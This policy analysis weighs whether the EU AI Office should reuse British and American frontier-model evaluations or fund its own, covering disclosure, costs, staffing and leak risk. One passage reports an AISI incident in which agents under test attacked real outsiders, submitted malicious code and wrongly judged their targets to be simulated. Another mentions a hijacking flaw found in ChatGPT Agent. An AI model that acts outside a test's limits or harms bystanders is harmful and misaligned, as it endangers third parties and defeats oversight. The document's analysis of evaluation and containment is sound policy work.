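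Inspect does not give that team AISI's private tasks and practice networks, or a closed model to test. The Canadian institute's paper on selective disclosure, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, says evaluators should at least describe how they built and checked any question set that is too dangerous to release, perhaps with some harmless examples.

The Canadian institute distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies and developers should see. It suggests that members of the network, which include the AI Office, could receive even the methods evaluators used to bypass safeguards.

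Developers are more cautious about disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects discussions among the leading AI companies, also proposes three levels of disclosure. But the Canadians would disclose as much as possible by default, whereas the Forum would share information more widely only if it was highly confident that this was safe. For biology tests, the AI Office would probably have to persuade the companies to include it among their trusted experts.

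Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Case-by-case decisions would suit the most sensitive results, but they could take too long when a launch is days away.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to keep evaluators' information private. If a closed model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see every test question. AISI might therefore hold back its best questions, or share them with the AI Office only if it agreed never to use them on a developer's servers.

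An access agreement can also affect what an evaluator reports. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators inside AI companies to keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. The AI Office could reasonably ask the same of AISI. Even if the technical details had to stay secret, the Office should know whether a developer could delay a report or remove a finding.

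Classification is harder to work around. If CAISI could say only that a model had done alarmingly well on a classified chemistry test, the AI Office could not check the questions or the grading, and it would also have trouble using the result in a legal case. The Office could ask CAISI to run the same test on a few open-weight models that European experts had already studied. If those models ranked in an implausible order, the Office would have reason to doubt the test. A plausible order would be mildly reassuring, but it would not show that CAISI had set the threshold for "alarming" correctly.

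### The minimum record

The Code of Practice already requires providers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as NAAIMES notes. The AI Office could apply the same standard to AISI and CAISI. ISED points to a template for evaluation reports that CAISI has published, so the three bodies would have a form to start from. To reuse a result in place of its own test, the AI Office would need at least:

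- **The model:** the exact checkpoint, the date, who hosted it, which safeguards were on, and any known differences from the version sold in Europe.
- **The question:** the threat that the evaluators had in mind, and what they decided before testing would count as success.
- **The set-up:** instructions, tools, token limit, temperature, reasoning effort and number of attempts, along with the settings that the evaluators tried and rejected.
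- **The tasks:** the tasks themselves or, if they are too dangerous to send, how the evaluators built them and how they know that each can be solved.
- **The runs:** complete logs of every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones, and of any AI grader's decisions.
- **The scores:** results for each task and attempt, a confidence interval, and the scores at several token limits.
- **Known problems:** technical faults, cheating, refusals, and signs that the model had noticed the test.
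- **The terms:** how long the evaluators had the model, what the developer could see or change, and any conflicts of interest.

The AI Office would need only the model version and a short description of the test to question a provider after a warning. To skip its own test because AISI reported finding no danger, the Office would need the whole record. Its engineers should read the logs of the failed runs first.

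## What a second evaluation costs and what it adds

Someone has to read those logs, and the AI Office has few people who can. In December 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) counted about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff by early summer 2026, and that its AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

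In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people. Vacancies or a different way of counting could explain the gap. A few days later, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people. Some of those 71 do other work, because the Office also supervises certain AI products, including those built into very large online platforms.

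Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least six new models between September and November 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough test of one risk takes six people one month. Testing two models a month for the Code's four specified risks would then require 48 people, more than the whole safety unit employs. The Office would also have to repeat some tests, since Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

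### Planned posts and contracts

The Commission wants to hire about 40 more people for the two units during 2027, if the budget allows. It is seeking technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) doesn't give the number of each. If the Commission filled every post and nobody left, the units would have about 111 people. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Pour Demain, one of the groups that wrote to EU leaders in November, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Voss wanted more than 200 people implementing the Act by the end of 2025.

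The Office also buys expertise. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) dates the €9.08 million tender for risk assessment to May 2025. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the value of each lot:

| Lot | Value |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| CBRN | €1.8 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
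| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million |

About 62% of the money goes to the three risks that AISI already studies most, and 26% to manipulation and sociotechnical risks. Specialists led by FAR.AI won the CBRN lot, although SamuelK, who works for a company that helps bidders, had feared that the usual consultancies would win because they know the paperwork.

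### The price of a European AISI

AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Dividing AISI's £66 million a year by 250 gives about £264,000 per employee, including a share of computing and other overheads. At that rate, a European team of 40 would cost roughly €12 million a year and a full copy of AISI about €76 million.

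These figures are rough, and salaries could raise or lower them. In autumn 2025 the AI Office was advertising jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with little tax. Transformer notes that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Public institutes will not match that, so they have to attract people who care about the work or want the experience.

The Office also hires only EU citizens, while AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was "very small" and that many in it preferred London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. The evaluation capacity the Commission plans for 2027 could avoid some of these limits if it had its own staff rules and an office outside Brussels.

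A European institute would need less computing power than one might expect from AISI's access to supercomputing. Closed models generally run on the developer's machines, so testers need large computers of their own mainly for open-weight models and for research. They may still have to pay for tokens. At an assumed price of €10 per million tokens, ten attempts at AISI's 32-step attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most €10,000. Five attempts at each of 70 shorter tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most €175,000. Doing both for two models a month could cost as much as €4.4 million a year, though the real bill would be lower because many runs would end early.

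The cost of secure facilities is harder to estimate. Hacking tests need practice networks that AI agents cannot leave, and weapons-related tests need people with security clearance and somewhere to read classified documents. National governments already have such staff and facilities, and borrowing them would be quicker than hiring and building in Brussels.

Member states have other bodies that could help. According to Glacis' *France's Implementation Status*, INESIA brings together French national bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. Germany has the BSI and plans an AI security institute. AI evaluation researchers also work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre in Seville, the CISPA security centre in Saarbrücken and the Polytechnic University of Valencia. A European institute could hire these groups for particular jobs, much as the AI Office has hired FAR.AI.

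The EU has also funded a pilot for "Union Testing Facilities", but according to Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, these would help national authorities check AI systems already on the market. They are not meant for testing frontier models before release. The Commission also cannot count on national governments to pay for much more. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing experts to technology companies, the Future of Life Institute reports.

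### What another test asks of a developer

An outside test takes up a developer's staff time even when the evaluator charges nothing. Lawyers negotiate the terms, engineers prepare a version of the model without filters, and someone has to answer questions when the tools break. Brundage and colleagues note that access usually depends on custom contracts, so the developer may have to start negotiations again with a second evaluator.

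If each evaluator needs four weeks, two evaluations delay a launch by eight weeks when they run one after the other, or by four if the developer can support both at once.

Paperwork adds to the burden. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team preparing five different packages for five jurisdictions because each has its own template. He proposes a standard summary of how evaluators ran each test, so that a regulator in Tokyo could judge whether a test done for Brussels met Japanese requirements. A standard template would cost far less than a second test and help every regulator, so the AI Office should adopt one even if it also builds a laboratory.

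The principle of proportionality in EU law limits how much the AI Office may ask for. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), written by AI Office officials and outside experts in a personal capacity, explains what the principle means for evaluations. An evaluation must tell the regulator enough about the risk to be worth doing. It must also be the least burdensome way to learn that much, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. The burden includes the cost of designing and running the test, as well as intrusions such as opening sensitive parts of a model.

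Developers have a good argument against exact repetition. If AISI has run a test and shared the complete record, a developer could say that reading it would be less burdensome and give the Office just as much information. Preferring its own tests would be a poor reason for the Office to repeat one. It would have a better reason if AISI had shared only a summary, if the European version of the model had different filters, or if the Office was repeating a small random sample to check AISI's reliability. The Office might also need its own evaluation before it could require the developer to reduce a risk.

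Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only when the results are worrying or unclear. Their three examples test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval points the model to code with a planted flaw, which makes the test cheap and easy. A model that clearly fails it is unlikely to succeed in the real world. BountyBench is closer to what security professionals do, but evaluators have to set up several systems. CyberGym covers more flaws than either and appears to be the most expensive.

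This approach would save the most money on weaker models. The leading models would pass the easy test immediately, so the Office would still have to run the expensive tests. But starting with cheap tests would spare smaller European developers a lot of trouble, and Mougan and colleagues say that regulators should weigh the burden against a provider's size.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example can illustrate what the AI Office would get for its money if a second evaluation cost €600,000. A model has 200 serious flaws that make it easier to misuse for hacking. The first tester finds 140 of them (70%). A second tester, working alone, would find 100 (50%).

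If the two testers' misses are independent, the second finds half of the 60 flaws the first missed. That adds 30, so together they find 170, or 85%.

But testers who read the same papers and use the same software tend to miss the same things. Suppose neither tester can find half of the 60 missed flaws, and the second finds half of the rest. It then adds only 15, for a total of 155, or 77.5%. The second tester still finds 100 flaws by itself, as before, but the first tester has already found 85 of them.

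Now suppose the second tester examines a risk that the first ignores, such as manipulation in Slovak, where there are also 200 serious flaws. Detection rises from 0 to 50%, so the second tester finds 100 new flaws for the same €600,000.

| What the second tester does | New flaws | Detection before and after | Cost per new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the same risk, with independent misses | 30 | 70% → 85% | €20,000 |
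| Tests the same risk, with shared blind spots | 15 | 70% → 77.5% | €40,000 |
| Tests a risk nobody else examines | 100 | 0% → 50% | €6,000 |

A different test therefore usually adds more than a repeated one. It can cover a new risk or examine a familiar one with a new method. A new method makes the two evaluations less likely to share blind spots. The Commission's private question sets should help in this way, but using SecureBio, which CAISI also uses, may not.

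The example treats all flaws as equally harmful, but some are worse than others. If the first and second hacking tests tend to miss the same flaws, repeating the test would be the better use of €600,000 only if the average hacking flaw was more than about seven times as harmful as the average manipulation flaw. If the tests miss flaws independently, the threshold falls to about three times. A flaw that helped someone make a biological weapon could easily be seven times as harmful as the average manipulation flaw, so the AI Office could reasonably pay for a second biology evaluation while relying on AISI for most hacking tests.

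A repeated test also adds more if the first tester sometimes fails to get the model. Suppose AISI misses one important launch in ten. If the AI Office relied on AISI alone, average detection would fall from 70% to 63%. A second tester with shared blind spots would raise the average to about 75%, a gain of 12 percentage points instead of the 7.5 it would add if AISI got every model. The gain is this large only if the second tester can get the models that AISI cannot. The AI Office has a good chance of getting models on sale in Europe, but probably not one that the US government is holding back.

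The AI Office could find out how much its blind spots overlap with AISI's. Both teams would test the same open-weight model without seeing each other's results, then compare the flaws they found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch and mark some fish, then see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If the two testers in the example missed flaws independently, they would have about 70 flaws in common. Multiplying their counts of 140 and 100, then dividing by 70, gives the true total of 200.

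If the teams shared blind spots, they would find 85 flaws in common, and the same calculation would give an estimate of only about 165. They would underestimate how many flaws remained because neither team could see them. A large overlap should therefore prompt the Office to try a different method, even though the agreement might look reassuring.

### What second testers have found

AISI's biological-weapons findings on GPT-5 are strong evidence for having one good outside tester, but weaker evidence for having two.

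CAISI and AISI have both tested OpenAI's products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, an attacker could have taken over the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. AISI was meanwhile testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. If OpenAI had worked only with AISI, it might well have released or kept selling a product with the flaws CAISI found.

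The two institutes' findings differed because they were looking for different things, so the case supports dividing the work. We cannot tell from it what CAISI would have found by repeating AISI's biological tests. Public reports rarely allow that comparison, because evaluators seldom test the same safeguards separately and publish both sets of findings. Christoph argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that a variety of methods can reveal risks that a single framework might miss. That is plausible, but he gives no example of this happening.

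Repeating a test can also catch mistakes, such as the wrong file name in the third joint exercise. A European team that reran a sample of AISI's tasks could spot such errors without finding any new flaws, so a rerun is worth doing even where a full second evaluation is not.

### Competing for the same people

Supporters of reliance worry that a European institute would hire its staff from AISI and leave Europe no safer. When the two testers in the example share blind spots, they find 77.5% of the flaws between them. If recruitment cut the first tester's detection rate from 70% to 60%, the two together would find only 70%, and Europe would have paid for a second tester without finding any more flaws than the first used to find alone. Countries that still relied on the first tester alone would be worse off.

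If the two testers' misses were independent, the first tester's detection rate would have to fall to 40% before the gain from adding a second tester disappeared. That gain is therefore most at risk when a new institute hires AISI's staff to repeat AISI's tests, because they would bring the same methods and blind spots.

Staff have so far moved both ways between AISI and the AI Office. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the AI Office, while at least two AI Office staff moved the other way in 2025, according to Transformer. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they give no sign that the AI Office is depleting AISI's staff. The Office's citizenship rule also limits whom it could hire from AISI.

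The usual reply is that new jobs attract new people. A student choosing between a career in AI evaluation and one in banking will consider how many jobs each offers, and AI evaluation currently has only a few hundred. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, had a record 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025. Many of them will go into policy rather than testing, but the number suggests that the field has no shortage of interested beginners. According to the European Commission's summary of its expert forum, the EU also trains a significant share of the world's AI talent. Much of that talent could presumably stay in Europe if there were good jobs.

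But it takes more than three months for a beginner to become an experienced evaluator, so competition for experienced staff will hurt most in the next year or two. The Commission's contracts make this worse. They run for one year at first and six at most, so the Office may have to let people go after training them. Some will join AISI or a private tester, which keeps their skills in the profession but is expensive for the Office.

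The Commission can reduce competition with AISI for staff by hiring people AISI is not looking for. The Commission's call already invites social scientists who can run experiments and surveys, and specialists in manipulation and fundamental rights. For example, hiring a psychologist from Bratislava who studies online persuasion would not take anyone from AISI's hacking team, and the psychologist might notice something in Slovak that evaluators in London would probably miss.

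## Whether giving more governments access makes models less secure

A second evaluator is another organisation that could lose control of dangerous material. The risk depends on what the evaluator holds. A thief could steal the model's weights or misuse an account with access to a version without safeguards. Test results could leak, and the model could do damage during testing.

### What an intruder could take

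Losing a model's weights is most serious, because a thief can remove the model's refusals and nobody can retrieve the copies. The weights of less capable models have leaked at least twice, apparently through people who had legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's older models.

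A stolen login to a model version without safeguards is dangerous only while it works. The developer can cancel it and may be able to see from its logs what the thief asked for.

Test results can be dangerous even in the hands of someone with no special access to the model. Before OpenAI fixed the weaknesses in GPT-5's biological-weapons safeguards, AISI's notes on them could have helped a terrorist with an ordinary account. Testing a model that is good at finding software flaws can also produce a list of real flaws, which stays dangerous until the software makers release fixes and people install them.

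Europe cannot avoid this danger by relying on AISI, because the AI Office needs the full record, including the sensitive material, to use a British result in place of its own test.

| What the evaluator has | What it can test | What a security failure could expose |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | The product as customers get it | The evaluator's findings |
| An account with safeguards reduced | The model's underlying abilities | The findings, and a more dangerous model until the developer closes the account |
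| Internal documents, systems and staff | The company's conduct and its unreleased models | Training methods, incident records and security arrangements |
| A copy of the weights | The model's inner workings and the effects of retraining | The model itself, permanently |

The risk of accidents depends less on the level of access than on what evaluators connect the model to. An agent with tools and an open internet connection can do harm even if nobody has stolen anything.

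Most evaluations need only the first two levels. In a hacking test, the evaluators send the model a task, and its replies control tools on the evaluators' machines. Uuk cites research showing that outside evaluators typically work this way, through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

He considers that a weakness, because some risks do not show up through an API. But in his main example, METR's test of OpenAI's o3, the evaluators lacked access to the model's internal reasoning, which a developer can show them without handing over the weights. Some research requires the weights, such as retraining a model to see how easily its refusals disappear, but evaluators can often do this on the developer's computers.

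The Commission has the legal power to demand access to weights, but it would rarely need its own copy. A copy in Brussels would also be expensive to protect. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that stealing them would take a long time. A European centre would have to build similar defences.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

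Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation holding something sensitive has a 1% chance of a serious leak each year, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* organisations has a serious leak in a given year is (1 − 0.01)^*n*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^*n*.

With three holders, say the developer, AISI and CAISI, the chance of at least one leak is about 3%. Adding one EU centre would raise it to about 4%. If each of the 27 member states had its own centre, the chance of a leak from at least one of those centres would be 24%, before counting the original three holders. This is a strong reason for Europe to have one centre where national experts can work together, instead of giving each member state separate access.

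National institutes are growing in number anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations like AISI in ten other countries, including France. If each asks for its own access, developers will have good reason to refuse some of them.

A new holder's security matters as much as the number of holders. If the EU centre had a 5% chance of a leak instead of 1%, the chance that at least one of the four holders would leak would be nearly 8%. It is also generous to assume that leaks are independent, because a flaw in software that all the holders use could expose several of them at once.

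By the same formula, the objection to adding a single European evaluator is weaker when a developer has already shared a model widely. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 52 organisations through Project Glasswing. If each had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 41%, and a 53rd holder would add only about 0.6 percentage points. The two kinds of access are not quite equal, because an evaluator may want a model with fewer safeguards than a company searching its own code for flaws. Even so, a developer that has trusted 52 organisations with a model needs a specific reason not to trust a European evaluator with it.

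### Is Brussels worse at keeping secrets?

One such reason would be a poor security record, and EU bodies have had breaches. In late 2020 attackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and copied documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online weeks later, and the agency found that the attackers had altered some in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. In 2024 the European Parliament told staff about a breach of its recruitment system that affected the personal data of more than 8,000 people.

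AI companies have had breaches too. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The public learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later. In November 2025 a hacker broke into Mixpanel, which supplied OpenAI with web analytics, and took the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their own models had broken into outside organisations.

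This is too little evidence to rank the two sides, especially since companies can keep many breaches secret. The medicines case is the most relevant to the AI Office, which will also collect confidential technical files from companies. It suggests that the Office should worry about securing its documents at least as much as securing its access to models.

In May, the Commission promised only to take the necessary precautions, according to The Decoder. It could do more to reassure developers. A developer could reasonably ask for an independent inspection of the European centre before sharing a version of its model without safeguards. The Commission could also reasonably ask whether AISI and the developer's own contractors had passed one.

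### AISI's accident

In July 2026, agents being tested at AISI acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Good protection against theft would not have prevented this. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI was using seven models to compare an existing practice network with a new one, and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about a fifth, went wrong, as did one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine were not independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere.

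On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a testing system and stopped every run within an hour. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code an agent had submitted to an open-source project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

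AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open, so the agents had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had considered the open connection an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. Its instructions did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up also led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task by the intended route. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

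AISI later recreated the test in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5. According to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), Anthropic called the model's behaviour in July severe.

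Evaluators therefore cannot count on a model to respect the limits of a test. AISI (2026) concluded that testing environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, also warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to limit each agent's permissions and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

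AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A European regulator that depended on the paused tests would have had to wait about two months.

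The accident happened at one of the world's most experienced testers, so a new European centre should expect accidents too. It could copy AISI's new controls from the start, which is much better than learning from an accident that it needs them. ENISA has particular reason to copy them because it has been testing Mythos 5 since September.

But the incident is weak evidence for leaving all testing to the developers, whose agents caused similar trouble that summer. It is better evidence for requiring any government or company to show that it can contain and stop high-risk tests before it runs them.

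### Access without spreading the model

Developers can let European evaluators in without sending them anything valuable, but each way of doing so costs the evaluators some independence.

With secure remote access, the model stays on the developer's machines, and evaluators connect from approved computers with logins that soon expire. This kind of access is probably enough for most tests of hacking ability. The drawback is that the developer may see the test questions.

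The Commission can have the developer switch off its logging to prevent this, but those logs could also show that a thief was using the Commission's account or that an agent had gone outside the test. Without them, the AI Office must do all the monitoring itself. One compromise would be to encrypt the logs and open them only after an incident, with both sides present.

Evaluators who work on the developer's premises can study the weights or confidential documents without taking a copy away. But they depend on the company's equipment and timetable, and may have to put their private test questions on its machines. They would also struggle to use classified information there. This is a serious loss for a government evaluator, since the AI Security Institute counts the use of national security expertise among the main benefits of state testing.

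Embedded evaluation goes further and would help with risks that arise before a model is ready for release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development, so a team that arrives a month before launch would miss them.

Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators in the autumn, a few days after it released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access. Martino Lena uses the two decisions to show how much still depends on a company's judgement. Anthropic could presumably choose which evaluators to invite and change its mind later.

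An embedded evaluator could leak secrets like any other insider, but half a dozen evaluators would add little to the number of people a large company already trusts. The harder problem is that evaluators who share an office with engineers for a year may start to adopt the engineers' views or hope for a job at the company.

The European Commission is asking experts whether embedded evaluators should rotate and observe cooling-off periods. It also asks when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether the published version should say so if a redaction affects the conclusions. Uuk has proposed that experts appointed by the Commission should not work for a provider for 12 months after their appointment ends, and the same rule would suit embedded evaluators. Rotation protects independence but weakens security, because each new evaluator is another person who knows the company's secrets.

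The Hungarian government proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts in an informal paper published in October (Bede, 2026). The team would join companies' work during development and testing, assess the risks, and could slow or stop the development of a model it considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, argued on 1 December that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough.

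Such a team would be more independent than evaluators chosen by a company, but getting it access would be much harder. The AI Act probably does not cover most models at that stage. A developer that worries about Europeans leaking its secrets would worry more about Europeans who could halt its projects, and the US government would probably see the team as foreign regulators operating in the United States.

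Tanács has called for an international agreement, which the full proposal would almost certainly need. If a developer consented, a team that could inspect and report but not stop anything could start sooner, though it would resemble the embedded evaluators that the AI Office is already discussing.

### The danger of having no access

Withholding a model from a friendly government also creates a security risk. European authorities lacked access to Mythos Preview this spring, so they had to rely mostly on other people's descriptions to prepare for a new kind of attacker. The White House wanted American agencies to see new models first so that they could secure their own systems, and European governments have the same need.

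Secrecy also helps for only a limited time, because open-weight models have usually caught up with closed ones in hacking within months. A government without access during those months loses much of its chance to prepare before criminals can download a model with similar abilities.

The leak calculation gives a rough way to compare the two dangers. A fourth holder with a 1% yearly chance of a leak raises the total chance by just under one percentage point. Giving it access then makes sense unless a leak would do more than about 100 times as much harm as a year of access would prevent. If the new holder's chance of a leak is 5%, the threshold falls to about 20 times.

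If a login leaks, the developer can cancel it within hours, so the leak is unlikely to do 100 times as much harm as the access prevents. Stolen weights could do that much harm if the model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Europe therefore has a good case for supervised access to the most capable models, but a poor case for holding copies of them.

Governments can also get some of the benefit without access to the model. If a test reveals a flaw in software that German hospitals use, the BSI only needs to know about the flaw. But someone has to use the model to test that software first, and AISI has little reason to spend its few weeks with a new model doing so.
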